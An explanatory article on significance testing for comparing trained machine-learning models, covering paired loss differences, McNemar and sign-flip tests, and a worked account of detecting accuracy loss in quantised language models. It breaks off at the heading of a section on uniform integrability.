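# Testing whether one trained model beats another on held-out data, and why simple tests give too many false positives

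## What exactly is tested when two trained models are compared?

A significance test for two trained models uses their results on a limited set of examples to judge whether one would make fewer errors than the other on new examples. Machine learning researchers run such tests to tell a real improvement from a lucky draw of test questions. The arithmetic is short, but comparisons often go wrong. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) reports that only one of five papers reviewed for a recent leading conference handled the comparison satisfactorily. One reason is that "B beats A" can mean several different things, and a test that rarely gives false positives for one meaning can give many for another.

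### Two classifiers and 1,000 photographs

Suppose a laboratory has two classifiers, A and B, that label photographs of red blood cells as infected with malaria or healthy. It runs both on the same 1,000 photographs, for which experts have supplied the correct labels. These photographs are a held-out set, or test set, because nobody used them to train the classifiers or to choose A and B from other candidates. A mislabels 120 photographs and B mislabels 100.

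A loss is a number scoring how bad a model's output is on one example. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a model that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. A missed infection may deserve a larger loss than a false alarm, and changing these weights can change which classifier is better. A model's risk is its expected loss on a new example from the population of interest. With losses of 0 and 1, the risk is the model's long-run error rate. Nobody can observe a risk directly, so the laboratory's 12 and 10 per cent are estimates.

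The laboratory tested both classifiers on the same photographs, so it can compare them one photograph at a time. The loss difference on photograph i, written D_i, is A's loss minus B's loss. It is +1 where only A errs, −1 where only B errs and 0 everywhere else, so positive values favour B. Photographs that exactly one classifier gets right are called discordant items. If A alone errs on 50 photographs, B alone on 30, and both on 70, there are 80 discordant items, and the mean loss difference over all 1,000 photographs is (50 − 30)/1,000 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

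B made 20 fewer errors on these photographs, and no test is needed to establish that. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that when language models answer a shared list of prompts, the gap between them on those prompts is a fixed quantity, and a hypothesis test is useful only if the prompts count as a random sample from a larger population. For the laboratory, that population might be every blood smear its hospital will process next year. Someone would then have to argue that the 1,000 photographs resemble a random draw from it.

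A test tries to reject the null hypothesis, which here is that A and B have equal risk. The p-value measures how well the data fit that hypothesis, and a smaller value indicates a poorer fit. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, *The ASA Statement on p values*, informally describes it as the probability, if a specified statistical model held, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the risks are equal, each discordant photograph is as likely to count against A as against B, like the toss of a fair coin. Eighty tosses split 50 to 30, or more unevenly, about 3 per cent of the time, so the p-value is about 0.03. This does not mean there is a 3 per cent probability that the classifiers are equally good. A small p-value also does not imply a large gap, because with enough data a test can reject the null hypothesis over an arbitrarily small difference.

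To turn a p-value into a decision, an analyst fixes a threshold in advance, often 5 per cent, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the threshold. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, or false positive. The threshold is the test's nominal level, the type I error rate that the test is supposed not to exceed. The test's size is the highest type I error rate it actually has across all situations where the null hypothesis holds. The null hypothesis of equal risk covers many situations. Both classifiers might err on 2 per cent of photographs or on 30 per cent, and their mistakes might nearly always coincide or hardly ever.

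Grinnell College's lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* (2023) state that a test has level α if and only if its size is at most α. In their example, the analyst rejects the hypothesised value when a normally distributed average lies more than c standard deviations of that average away from it. The type I error rate is 31.7 per cent for c = 1, 4.6 per cent for c = 2 and 0.3 per cent for c = 3. A test is "inflated" when its size is above its nominal level. Someone who uses a nominal 5 per cent test with a false positive rate of 20 per cent will report four times as many false improvements as intended.

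Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis. It is easy to get a small size with no power by never rejecting, or full power with a size of 1 by always rejecting. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting degraded language models, requires a useful test to control the type I error and considers power only among tests that do.

### Three claims behind "B beats A"

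So far the comparison has been between two particular classifiers. The trained-model claim is that these two have different risks. This is the claim a hospital cares about when it decides which one to install.

Someone who invents training techniques is usually making the training-method claim, which is that two training methods differ in risk on average over training sets and random seeds. A training method is the whole procedure that turns a training set and a seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, into a trained model. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, define the average in this claim for training sets of one fixed size. They count tuning and choosing a stopping point as parts of the method, provided those steps use only the training data.

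The best-predictor claim compares two model classes and does not involve training. A model class is a set of possible prediction rules, such as all rules that use a patient's age and blood pressure. Its best predictor is the rule with the lowest risk in the population, which *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) calls the oracle prediction function. The claim is that the best rule in one class has lower risk than the best rule in the other. Researchers make this claim when they want to know whether a measurement carries any information about the outcome, regardless of the software used to fit the models. In *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, Zhao and Williamson (2026) ask whether groups of HIV's genetic features carry information about the virus's sensitivity to an antibody.

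The trained-model claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose A and B come from the same training method, run on the same kind of data with different seeds. Half of all runs produce a classifier with a risk of 10 per cent, and half produce one with a risk of 12 per cent. The best rule in the class has a risk of 8 per cent. If A has a risk of 12 per cent and B has a risk of 10 per cent, the trained-model claim is true, and the hospital should install B. The training-method claim is false because A and B come from the same method, which averages 11 per cent. The best-predictor claim is also false because A and B come from the same class, which has one best rule.

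The best-predictor claim can also be true while the fitted models point the other way. Zhao and Williamson compare a "full" model, which may use every feature, with a "reduced" model that must do without some of them. Under squared-error loss, and for classes rich enough to contain the true average outcome given the features, they derive an exact relation:

gap between fitted models = gap between best rules + (reduced model's excess risk) − (full model's excess risk)

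The gap between the best rules and the gap between the fitted models are each the reduced risk minus the full risk. A model's excess risk is the mean squared distance between its predictions and those of the best rule in its class. Suppose the best reduced rule has a risk of 1.00 and the best full rule 0.95, so the extra features are worth 0.05. The full model has more to learn from the same data, so its excess risk might be 0.09 when the reduced model's is only 0.02. The gap between the fitted models is then 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.09 = −0.02, which means the full model predicts worse despite its extra features. The two gaps are equal only when the excess risks are equal. A confidence interval for one gap works for the other only if the difference between the excess risks shrinks faster than the statistical noise in the mean loss difference, which falls like 1/√n with n examples. Zhao and Williamson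 therefore require the root-mean-square distance to each best rule to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4, so that its square, the excess risk, shrinks faster than 1/√n.

Authors switch between these claims without noticing. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) describes a typical case, in which a paper states that logistic regression performs well on some problem, a claim about a method, but supports it with the held-out score of one fitted model.

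### Dietterich's nine questions

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives the standard taxonomy of such questions. It separates work on a single application domain from work across several. It divides single-domain questions by whether they concern a classifier or a learning algorithm (a training method, in the terms above), whether the aim is to estimate accuracy or to choose between two candidates, and whether there is enough data to set some aside for testing. These three distinctions give eight questions, and the comparison across domains is the ninth.

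| Aim | Enough data for a separate test set | Small data set |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one classifier's accuracy | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| Choose between two classifiers | Question 3 | Question 4 |
| Estimate one algorithm's accuracy | Question 5 | Question 6 |
| Choose between two algorithms | Question 7 | Question 8 |
| Choose between two algorithms across several domains | Question 9 | Question 9 |

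Two of Dietterich's examples illustrate the difference between comparing classifiers and comparing algorithms. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells ships one finished classifier, so it needs an answer to Question 3. When a company sells an email program with a junk filter, it ships the learning algorithm, which will retrain on each customer's flagged messages, so it has to choose between algorithms.

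The trained-model claim is Question 3, and the training-method claim is Question 7 or 8. Question 4 cannot be answered directly because there is no separate test set. Researchers tend to answer Question 8 instead, by finding out which algorithm usually does better on data sets of that size, and then keep that algorithm's classifier. The best-predictor claim matches no question in the table, since a best predictor is neither a classifier that anyone has built nor an algorithm.

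Dietterich also listed four sources of random variation that can mislead a comparison. The test sample may happen to suit one classifier. The training sample may happen to suit one algorithm, and adding or deleting a few examples can greatly change the result of an unstable algorithm, such as one that builds decision trees. Randomness within the algorithm, such as a neural network's starting weights, can produce different models from identical data. Finally, some labels may be wrong. If a fixed fraction η of the labels in a two-class problem is flipped at random, a true error rate e is measured as η + (1 − 2η)e. With 5 per cent label noise, even a perfect classifier has a measured error rate of 5 per cent, and a true gap of two points shrinks to 1.8.

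A test of the trained-model claim needs to account only for random variation in the test sample and its label noise. The training sample and seed were fixed before the test began, so their effects are already part of the classifiers. A test of the training-method claim must account for all four sources of variation. The best-predictor claim is defined without reference to training samples or seeds, but they still matter in practice because nobody knows the best rules and fitted models have to be used instead. Tests of this claim can also become unreliable when both models approach the same rule.

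Williams reduces the nine questions to three: comparing predictors on one task, algorithms on one task, and algorithms across tasks. Even when comparing predictors, Williams would average the loss over random initialisations, which makes sense for someone who will train the network again. A single released model has only one initialisation, so this averaging does not apply to it.

### Why held-out data make the trained-model claim easy

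Once training is over, A and B are fixed functions, so each loss difference D_i depends only on photograph i and its correct label. It is computed the same way for every photograph, by subtracting B's loss from A's. If the photographs are independent draws from the population, the D_i are independent draws from a single distribution. The mean of that distribution is the risk of A minus the risk of B, because the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations. Comparing two trained models, however complex, then means estimating one mean from n independent observations. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, makes the same argument for the error of a single classifier.

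The argument doesn't depend on how the models work or where they came from. Dietterich remarks that a classifier could just as well come from interviewing an expert. A and B may also make strongly related mistakes, because the argument requires independence between photographs, not between models.

The argument does require the models to be independent of the test data. It fails on the training examples because the models were fitted to them. It also fails, less obviously, in a public competition where entrants see their score on a held-out set and use it to adjust their next entry. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) warns that the score is a reliable estimate only when the model is independent of the held-out data. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), on multi-step reasoning models, includes this condition in its protocol. The paper reports eighteen paired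 comparisons on 32,768 independent test records each. Its guarantee requires the candidate models to be fixed before anyone inspects the evaluation data, and its conclusions cover only those fixed models. It reports the architecture comparisons separately for each of three seeds.

That restraint is necessary because a large held-out set alone cannot support a claim about training methods. Eve and colleagues split the variance of a test score into evaluation noise, which comes from the finite test set, and training instability, which is the variation in true risk from one training run to the next. For the identical programs above, tested on 1,000 photographs, each part has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. With 100,000 photographs, the evaluation noise drops to a tenth of a point, but the training instability stays the same. Dietterich advises running each algorithm several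 times and measuring the variation. He would compare algorithms using a test based on a single training run only if there were reason to think that training samples and seeds matter little.

Treating a test of two trained models as a test of their training methods can produce many false positives, as a rough calculation with the identical programs shows. Suppose the laboratory repeatedly trains a new pair of classifiers and tests each pair at the 5 per cent level on 1,000 new photographs, and that the two classifiers always disagree on 8 per cent of them. In half of the pairs the risks are equal, and the test rejects 5 per cent of the time. In the other half the risks differ by two points, and it rejects about 61 per cent of the time. Over all pairs, it rejects 33 per cent of the time. The test is valid for the trained-model claim, because its false positive rate is 5 per cent when the risks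 are equal and its other rejections are correct. But the training methods are identical, so every rejection is a false positive for the training-method claim, and the false positive rate for that claim is 33 per cent. With enough photographs the test detects every two-point gap, and this rate rises to just over one half.

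## How do paired loss differences become a significance test?

One fixed, trained model beats another if its expected loss is lower. The usual test divides the mean loss difference on the test set by its standard error, which estimates how much that mean would vary from one random test set to the next. If the ratio is far enough from zero, the test rejects the null hypothesis that the two models have equal expected loss.

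### From 400 loss differences to a p-value

Suppose the laboratory's classifiers now give each photograph a probability of infection instead of a label. The loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for an infected cell and 0 for a healthy one. The laboratory runs both classifiers on 400 photographs and works out the following:

1. The loss differences, D_i, one for each photograph.
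2. The mean. The 400 differences average 0.012, in B's favour.
3. The sample variance, s². This is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, divided by n − 1. Its square root, s, is 0.10 here.
4. The standard error, s/√n = 0.10/20 = 0.005.
5. The studentised statistic, z = 0.012/0.005 = 2.4.

If the risks are equal, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A draw from this distribution is at least 2.4 away from zero, in either direction, about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.016. A test at the 5 per cent level rejects equal risks when z lies beyond ±1.96, so it rejects them here. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.012 ± 1.96 × 0.005, or 0.002 to 0.022. It contains exactly the values of the true risk difference that the same test would not reject.

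The bell curve comes from the central limit theorem. If the D_i are independent draws from one distribution with a finite variance σ², the distribution of their mean approaches a normal curve with standard deviation σ/√n as n grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution. But the theorem uses the true σ, which nobody knows. The test also needs a consistent variance estimate, meaning one that gets arbitrarily close to the true variance with enough data. For independent draws s² has this property, so s/σ approaches 1, and putting s in place of σ leaves the limiting curve unchanged. (Statisticians call this step Slutsky's theorem.)

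The test also needs the second result, that the variance estimate converges to the true variance. If the estimate converged to half the true variance, z would be too large by a factor of √2, and a nominal 5 per cent test would reject a true null hypothesis about 17 per cent of the time, however much data the laboratory collected. Related test items can cause this kind of error. Small samples cause a different kind, because both results describe only what happens as n grows.

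The paired t-test uses the same ratio but compares it with Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails allow for the error in s. The test is exact when the D_i are normally distributed. With 400 differences, p rises only from 0.016 to 0.017. With 10 differences, the two-sided 5% threshold for the ratio rises from 1.96 to 2.26.

Some researchers instead estimate the standard error by bootstrapping. They draw many new test sets from the original items, with replacement, and measure how much the mean varies across them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many independent questions, since the formula gives the same estimate directly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows algebraically that the bootstrap variance equals the sample variance for right-or-wrong scores.

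### What happens when the analyst ignores the pairing

Published results often give only each model's average score and its standard error. An analyst can still compare two such scores with an unpaired test, which treats them as if they came from separate sets of examples. To see what this costs, write A and B for the two models' losses on the same random item, with means μ_A and μ_B. The variance of the loss difference is the expected value of

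((A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B))² = (A − μ_A)² + (B − μ_B)² − 2(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B)

Taking the expectation of each term gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the items that give A an unusually high loss tend to do the same to B. An unpaired test leaves this term out. If both losses have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the true variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), while the unpaired test uses 2σ². Pairing therefore removes a fraction ρ of the variance. (Miller's own illustration, with a correlation of 0.5, reports a saving of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

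For a worked example, suppose two language models answer the same 1,000 questions, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer:

| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| A right | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

A errs on 20 per cent of 1,000 questions, B errs on 18 per cent, and both err on 14 per cent. The variance of a 0-or-1 loss with error rate e is e(1 − e), which gives 0.16 for A and 0.1476 for B. An unpaired test adds these, so the standard error is √(0.3076/1,000) = 0.0175, z = 0.02/0.0175 = 1.14 and p is about 0.25. A paired test also subtracts twice the covariance, which is the rate of shared errors minus the rate expected if the models' errors were independent, 0.14 − 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.104. This leaves a variance of 0.0996 and a standard error of 0.00998, so z is 2.00 and p is about 0.045. The unpaired test ignores the covariance,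 which makes its variance about three times as large as it should be.

Two models' scores on the same questions are usually positively correlated, because some questions are hard for nearly every model. Wang measured this correlation on more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference is close to the variance of one model's score. This is half of what an unpaired test assumes, so the typical correlation is about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model near 50 per cent accuracy would need a lead of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test and about 8 points in a paired one. The exceptions include multiple-choice tests on which the models do little better than guess, where the noise was closer to that of independent answers. Much earlier, experiments in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance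 of result differences* had shown that tests assuming independence often understated the significance of differences between language-processing systems.

An unpaired test of this kind is too conservative. In large samples, when the risks and variances are equal, its actual false positive rate at the nominal 5 per cent level is the probability that a standard normal draw lies beyond ±1.96/√(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.68, the correlation in the table above, that is about 0.06 per cent. With a test this strict, the laboratory would miss many real improvements.

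When the correlation is negative, the unpaired test instead rejects a true null hypothesis too often. Suppose two models each err on 20 per cent of items but never on the same item. The correlation is −0.25, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis 8 per cent of the time. In the most extreme case, each model is right on exactly the half of the items that the other gets wrong. The unpaired variance is then half the true variance, and the false positive rate reaches 17 per cent.

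Dietterich built a simulation in which this weakness appears. Algorithm A erred more often on one half of the population, algorithm B erred more often on the other half, and their overall error rates were equal. A random test set usually contained more items from one half, which favoured one algorithm, so the unpaired test's false positive rate exceeded its nominal level. The test had an acceptable false positive rate but low power on three more realistic tasks, where Dietterich compared a decision-tree program with a nearest-neighbour classifier after adjusting them to equal accuracy. He suspected that most learning algorithms make their mistakes near the boundary between classes, and so fail on similar items. He still saw no justification for ever using the unpaired test on shared items, since the correct test takes no extra effort.

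An analyst without item-level results can still calculate the paired standard error if a report includes each model's standard error (SE_A and SE_B) and the correlation between the two models' scores. The squared paired standard error is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation. Miller therefore asks authors to publish score correlations alongside paired differences and their standard errors.

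### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores

When every answer is right or wrong, D_i is zero except on the discordant items, and the test reduces to counting. Let n_A be the number of items on which only A errs and n_B the number on which only B errs, so that m = n_A + n_B is the number of discordant items. If the risks are equal, n_A behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin, as with the laboratory's 80 discordant photographs. That number has mean m/2 and standard deviation √m/2, and standardising it gives

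z = (n_A − m/2)/(√m/2) = (n_A − n_B)/√(n_A + n_B)

McNemar's test, from *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947), uses the square of this ratio as its statistic. In the worked example, z = (60 − 40)/√100 = 2.0 and p is 0.046. These values differ slightly from the paired z-test's because McNemar's formula uses the variance under the null hypothesis, m/n = 0.1, while the paired z-test uses the sample variance, 0.0996.

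McNemar's formula does not use the 900 questions on which the models agree. Adding a million questions that both models answer correctly would shrink the estimated accuracy gap almost to nothing but leave z at 2.0. The p-value depends heavily on the number of discordant items. For a net gap of 20 errors, it is 0.046 with a 60–40 split, 0.32 with a 210–190 split and, by coin-toss probabilities, about two in a million with a 20–0 split.

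The exact form of the test adds up those coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using the bell curve. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of 60 or more heads is 0.0284. Doubling this to include 40 or fewer gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.057. The exact test therefore does not reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, although McNemar's approximate test does.

| Test on the 1,000 questions | Statistic | Two-sided p |
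|---|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| Paired z-test | 2.00 | 0.045 |
| McNemar's test | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| McNemar's test with continuity correction | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Exact McNemar test | 60 of 100 | 0.057 |
| Mid-p McNemar test | 60 of 100 | 0.046 |

The exact test and the normal approximation disagree because the counts are whole numbers, so no cut-off gives a false positive rate of exactly 5 per cent. With 100 discordant items, rejecting at 60–40 or a more uneven split gives a rate of 5.7 per cent, while starting at 61–39 gives 3.5 per cent. The exact test uses the stricter rule because its false positive rate must never exceed the nominal level, and the normal approximation uses the looser one here. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between the counts before dividing, which brings the approximation close to the exact answer. The mid-p version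 counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail, which lowers the exact p-value at 60–40 from 0.057 to 0.046.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rates of these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs of observations, at a nominal level of 5 per cent. The plain approximate test exceeded 5 per cent in 29 per cent of the scenarios, but its highest rate was only 5.4 per cent. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0 per cent and never went above 3.7 per cent. The mid-p test never exceeded 5 per cent, although this has not been proven to hold in general. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against both the exact test and the continuity correction because those two lose power. An analyst who needs a proven limit on the false positive rate has to accept some of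 that loss.

Recent papers use different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which covers 19 models, uses the continuity correction. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact two-sided test for right-or-wrong answers and a paired t-test for real-valued translation scores. With thousands of discordant items, the versions give nearly the same result. In a borderline case such as a 60–40 split, the choice of version determines whether the difference is significant, so the analyst has to choose before seeing the counts.

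### Flipping the signs

The paired permutation test, or sign-flip test, is the counterpart of the exact McNemar test for real-valued losses. The analyst keeps the size of every D_i, gives each a random plus or minus sign, and recomputes the mean. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the mean would tend to be if the sign of each difference were due to chance. If k of m random patterns give a mean at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

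Flipping the sign of D_i is the same as swapping the two models' outputs on item i. *An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar* describes the test this way. For each of 400 sentences, the procedure randomly coloured one model's grammatical analysis red and the other's blue. Repeating this 10,000 times showed how often the red and blue error rates differed by as much as the two models' error rates did. If a single badly analysed sentence caused the whole gap, the random gap would be as large half the time. Swapping outputs also works for scores that are not averages over items, such as the F-score, which combines how many of a system's detections are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. The analyst recomputes the whole score after each round of swaps.

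The test's exact null hypothesis is stronger than equal risk. It requires the distribution of D_i to be symmetric about zero, so that a difference of any size is as likely to be positive as negative (+0.3 is as likely as −0.3, for example). For right-or-wrong scores, the two hypotheses are the same, because the only possible differences are −1, 0 and +1, and their mean is zero only if −1 and +1 are equally likely. In the worked example, flipping signs at random is equivalent to tossing 100 coins, and the two-sided p-value converges to the exact value of 0.057.

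When losses are real-valued, two models can have equal risk even though the distribution of their loss differences is asymmetric. Suppose A's loss is higher than B's by 0.01 on 99 per cent of items and lower by 0.99 on the remaining 1 per cent. The risks are equal, since 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99. A test set of 50 items has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of the rare items. All 50 differences are then +0.01, and almost no way of flipping their signs gives a mean as far from zero, so the test rejects. It therefore falsely rejects equal risk about 60 per cent of the time.

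Dutz and Zhang (2025), in *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples*, prove that once the differences can take more than four values, no randomisation test has an exact guarantee for the hypothesis that their mean is zero, so changing how the data are transformed can't fix this. The problem shrinks as the sample grows. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves, under conditions on the variances, that the sign-flip test's false positive rate approaches the nominal level even when the terms are very skewed. *Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) reaches a similar result for independent draws with a finite third moment. When used to test for equal risk on real-valued losses, the sign-flip test therefore depends on sample size much as the z-test does.

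*Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) uses a one-sided sign-flip test to judge whether artificial training data improves a model. It states its null hypothesis in terms of symmetry, which is the condition the test's guarantee requires.

### Detecting degraded language models

Jonas Kübler and colleagues at Amazon built a complete testing procedure from these parts in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Companies try to make language models cheaper to run, for example by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. An engineer then needs to know whether the optimised model has lost accuracy. If A is the optimised model and B is the original, n_A counts the questions that only A gets wrong.

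The engineer only worries about a loss of accuracy, so the test is one-sided. Its p-value is the probability of n_A or more heads in n_A + n_B fair coin tosses. For the 60–40 split, the p-value is 0.028, half the two-sided value. The one-sided test is valid only if the engineer chose the direction before seeing the results.

Kübler and colleagues describe a comparison between two models with two quantities. The flip probability p is the chance that exactly one of the models answers a random question correctly. The degradation probability q is the chance that, given a flip, the optimised model is the one that fails. The accuracy drop is δ = p(2q − 1), so accuracy has fallen exactly when q is above one half. A large number of flips doesn't by itself show that accuracy fell, because the optimised model can gain as many correct answers as it loses.

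An optimised model is nearly a copy of the original, so pairing helps even more than usual. With accuracy near 50 per cent and a flip probability near 10 per cent, which Kübler and colleagues give as typical, an unpaired calculation gives a single difference a variance of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the models are equally accurate, the true variance is the flip probability, 0.1. Ignoring the pairing therefore overstates the variance fivefold and the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

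For large n and small drops, the power of the one-sided 5 per cent test is approximately

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(n/p))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. With 1,000 questions, a flip probability of 10 per cent and a true drop of two points, δ√(n/p) is 2 and the power is 64 per cent. The number of questions needed for a given drop is proportional to the flip probability. To detect a drop of 0.2 points with 95 per cent power takes about 270,000 questions if 10 per cent of answers flip, but about 54,000 if 2 per cent do.

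Questions on which the two models always agree add computation but no statistical power. Removing them raises δ and p in the same proportion and lowers n to match, which leaves δ√(n/p) unchanged. Kübler and colleagues looked for such questions by running the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Dropping these cut the benchmark nearly in half but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit quantisation. However, the shorter benchmark tests a narrower claim, because it misses cases where an optimisation breaks answers that the original always gets right.

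The main experiments used six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers left out the mathematics benchmark because of a problem reading the answers, which left 20,282 questions. The table gives some of the results. A positive drop means lower accuracy than the original, and the p-values come from pooling all the questions.

| Model and change | Drop (points) | Flips | p |
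|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command run again | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different chips (A100) | −0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating-point version (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit floating-point version (FP8-dynamic) | 0.20 | 3.2% | 0.063 |
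| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |
| Llama 8B base model, pruned and distilled | 2.59 | 21.0% | below 10⁻¹⁸ |

The first two rows are lossless changes, which in theory don't alter the model's answers. The researchers tried two more such changes, using different serving software and running on one processor instead of eight. Answers still flipped on 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of questions, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. The test flagged none of the four changes. This is reassuring but weak evidence about the false positive rate, since a test with a false positive rate of 20 per cent would also flag none of the four about 41 per cent of the time. A simulation with 1,000 repetitions per setting gives stronger evidence. In it, the test's false positive rate stayed at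 or below 5 per cent, apart from simulation noise.

Counting flips is not enough to tell whether a lossy change reduces accuracy. The two 8-bit versions of Llama 8B with about 9 per cent flips differed in accuracy: one lost no measurable accuracy and the other lost 0.79 points. An earlier rule of thumb, which treats 5 per cent flips as a warning, would flag both, and another, which tolerates accuracy drops of up to two points, would pass both. The largest drop, 39 points for the 70B model with 4-bit weights, apparently came from a bug in the serving software, because the same model did much better in other software.

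For the 70B model with an 8-bit cache, whether the difference is significant depends on whether the test is paired. The optimised model failed 453 questions that the original passed, and the original failed 395 that the optimised model passed. A paired test gives a z of 1.99, while an unpaired test on the same data gives 0.58.

Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks in three ways. The pooled test adds up n_A and n_B over all the benchmarks and gives every question equal weight. In their simulations, it was the most powerful when the model got slightly worse on every benchmark. The max-drop test calculates McNemar's z for each benchmark, takes the largest, and uses simulated coin tosses to find how often chance alone would produce a maximum that large. It works best when the model gets worse on only one benchmark. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln(p) over the separate p-values and compares the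 total with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Its power was between that of the other two.

The methods can disagree. For a version of Llama 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but Fisher's method and the max-drop test both gave about 0.01. Most of the evidence for a difference came from one set of science questions, where 17 flips went against the optimised model and 4 went in its favour.

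Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5 per cent. This rule guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 15 per cent, although the simulated rate was lower. A Bonferroni correction would guarantee 5 per cent by requiring a p-value below 0.0167, a third of the original level. The 70B model with the 8-bit cache had p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, so it would no longer count as degraded. That model is the main evidence for the paper's claim that the method can detect drops of 0.3 points, so the claim holds only for someone who chose the pooled test or the max-drop test in advance.

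For scores that are not just right or wrong, the procedure uses sign flips instead. On TruthfulQA, scored by how closely an answer's wording matched a correct one, this test gave a p-value of 0.00001 for 4-bit quantisation of Llama 8B. Reducing each score to pass or fail raised the p-value to 0.042, and counting only which model scored higher gave 0.023. Kübler and colleagues say that the sign-flip version controls type I errors at any sample size. By Dutz and Zhang's result, this holds if the score differences are symmetric under the null hypothesis, but equal average scores are not enough.

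A model that passes the test may still be slightly worse. For the FP8-dynamic version of the 70B model, p = 0.063 and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy drop runs from about −0.05 to 0.44 points. An engineer who wants to show that a change is harmless needs an equivalence test. The engineer chooses the largest acceptable drop in advance, and the test succeeds only if the data rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such tests with a paired design and a check on two samples from the same model, where any difference found is a false alarm.

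## When can the normal approximation be trusted?

A z-test's p-value is accurate only if the standardised mean loss difference is close to normally distributed, and no fixed number of test items guarantees that. How close it is depends on how many items are informative about the difference and on how skewed or heavy-tailed the differences are. For example, ten thousand items can be too few if two models disagree on only four of them, while a hundred can be enough if they disagree on forty.

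### The Berry–Esseen bound

The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the distribution of a mean can be from the normal curve. Suppose the loss differences are independent draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and write D̄ for their average. Then for every x,

|P(√n(D̄ − μ)/σ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C × E|D − μ|³ / (σ³√n)

where C is a constant, for which 0.48 is large enough. In words, the error of the approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but its starting level depends on the ratio E|D − μ|³/σ³. That ratio is 1.6 for normal draws and much larger when a few rare, large differences supply most of the variance.

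For right-or-wrong scores, if the risks are equal and the models disagree on a fraction p of items, D is +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each and 0 otherwise. Both σ² and the third absolute moment then equal p, so the bound becomes 0.48/√(np), where np is the expected number of discordant items. Ten thousand items with 0.1 per cent disagreement and a hundred items with 10 per cent disagreement both give an expected ten discordant items and a bound of 0.15.

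The bound covers the worst case, so it is too loose to show that a particular test is accurate. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 2,300 discordant items, yet Fagerland and colleagues found that the false positive rate of McNemar's approximate test never exceeded 5.4 per cent with 10 to 100 pairs. The formula also uses the true σ, but a similar bound with a larger constant holds for the studentised statistic, which uses an estimate of σ.

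### Uniform integrability

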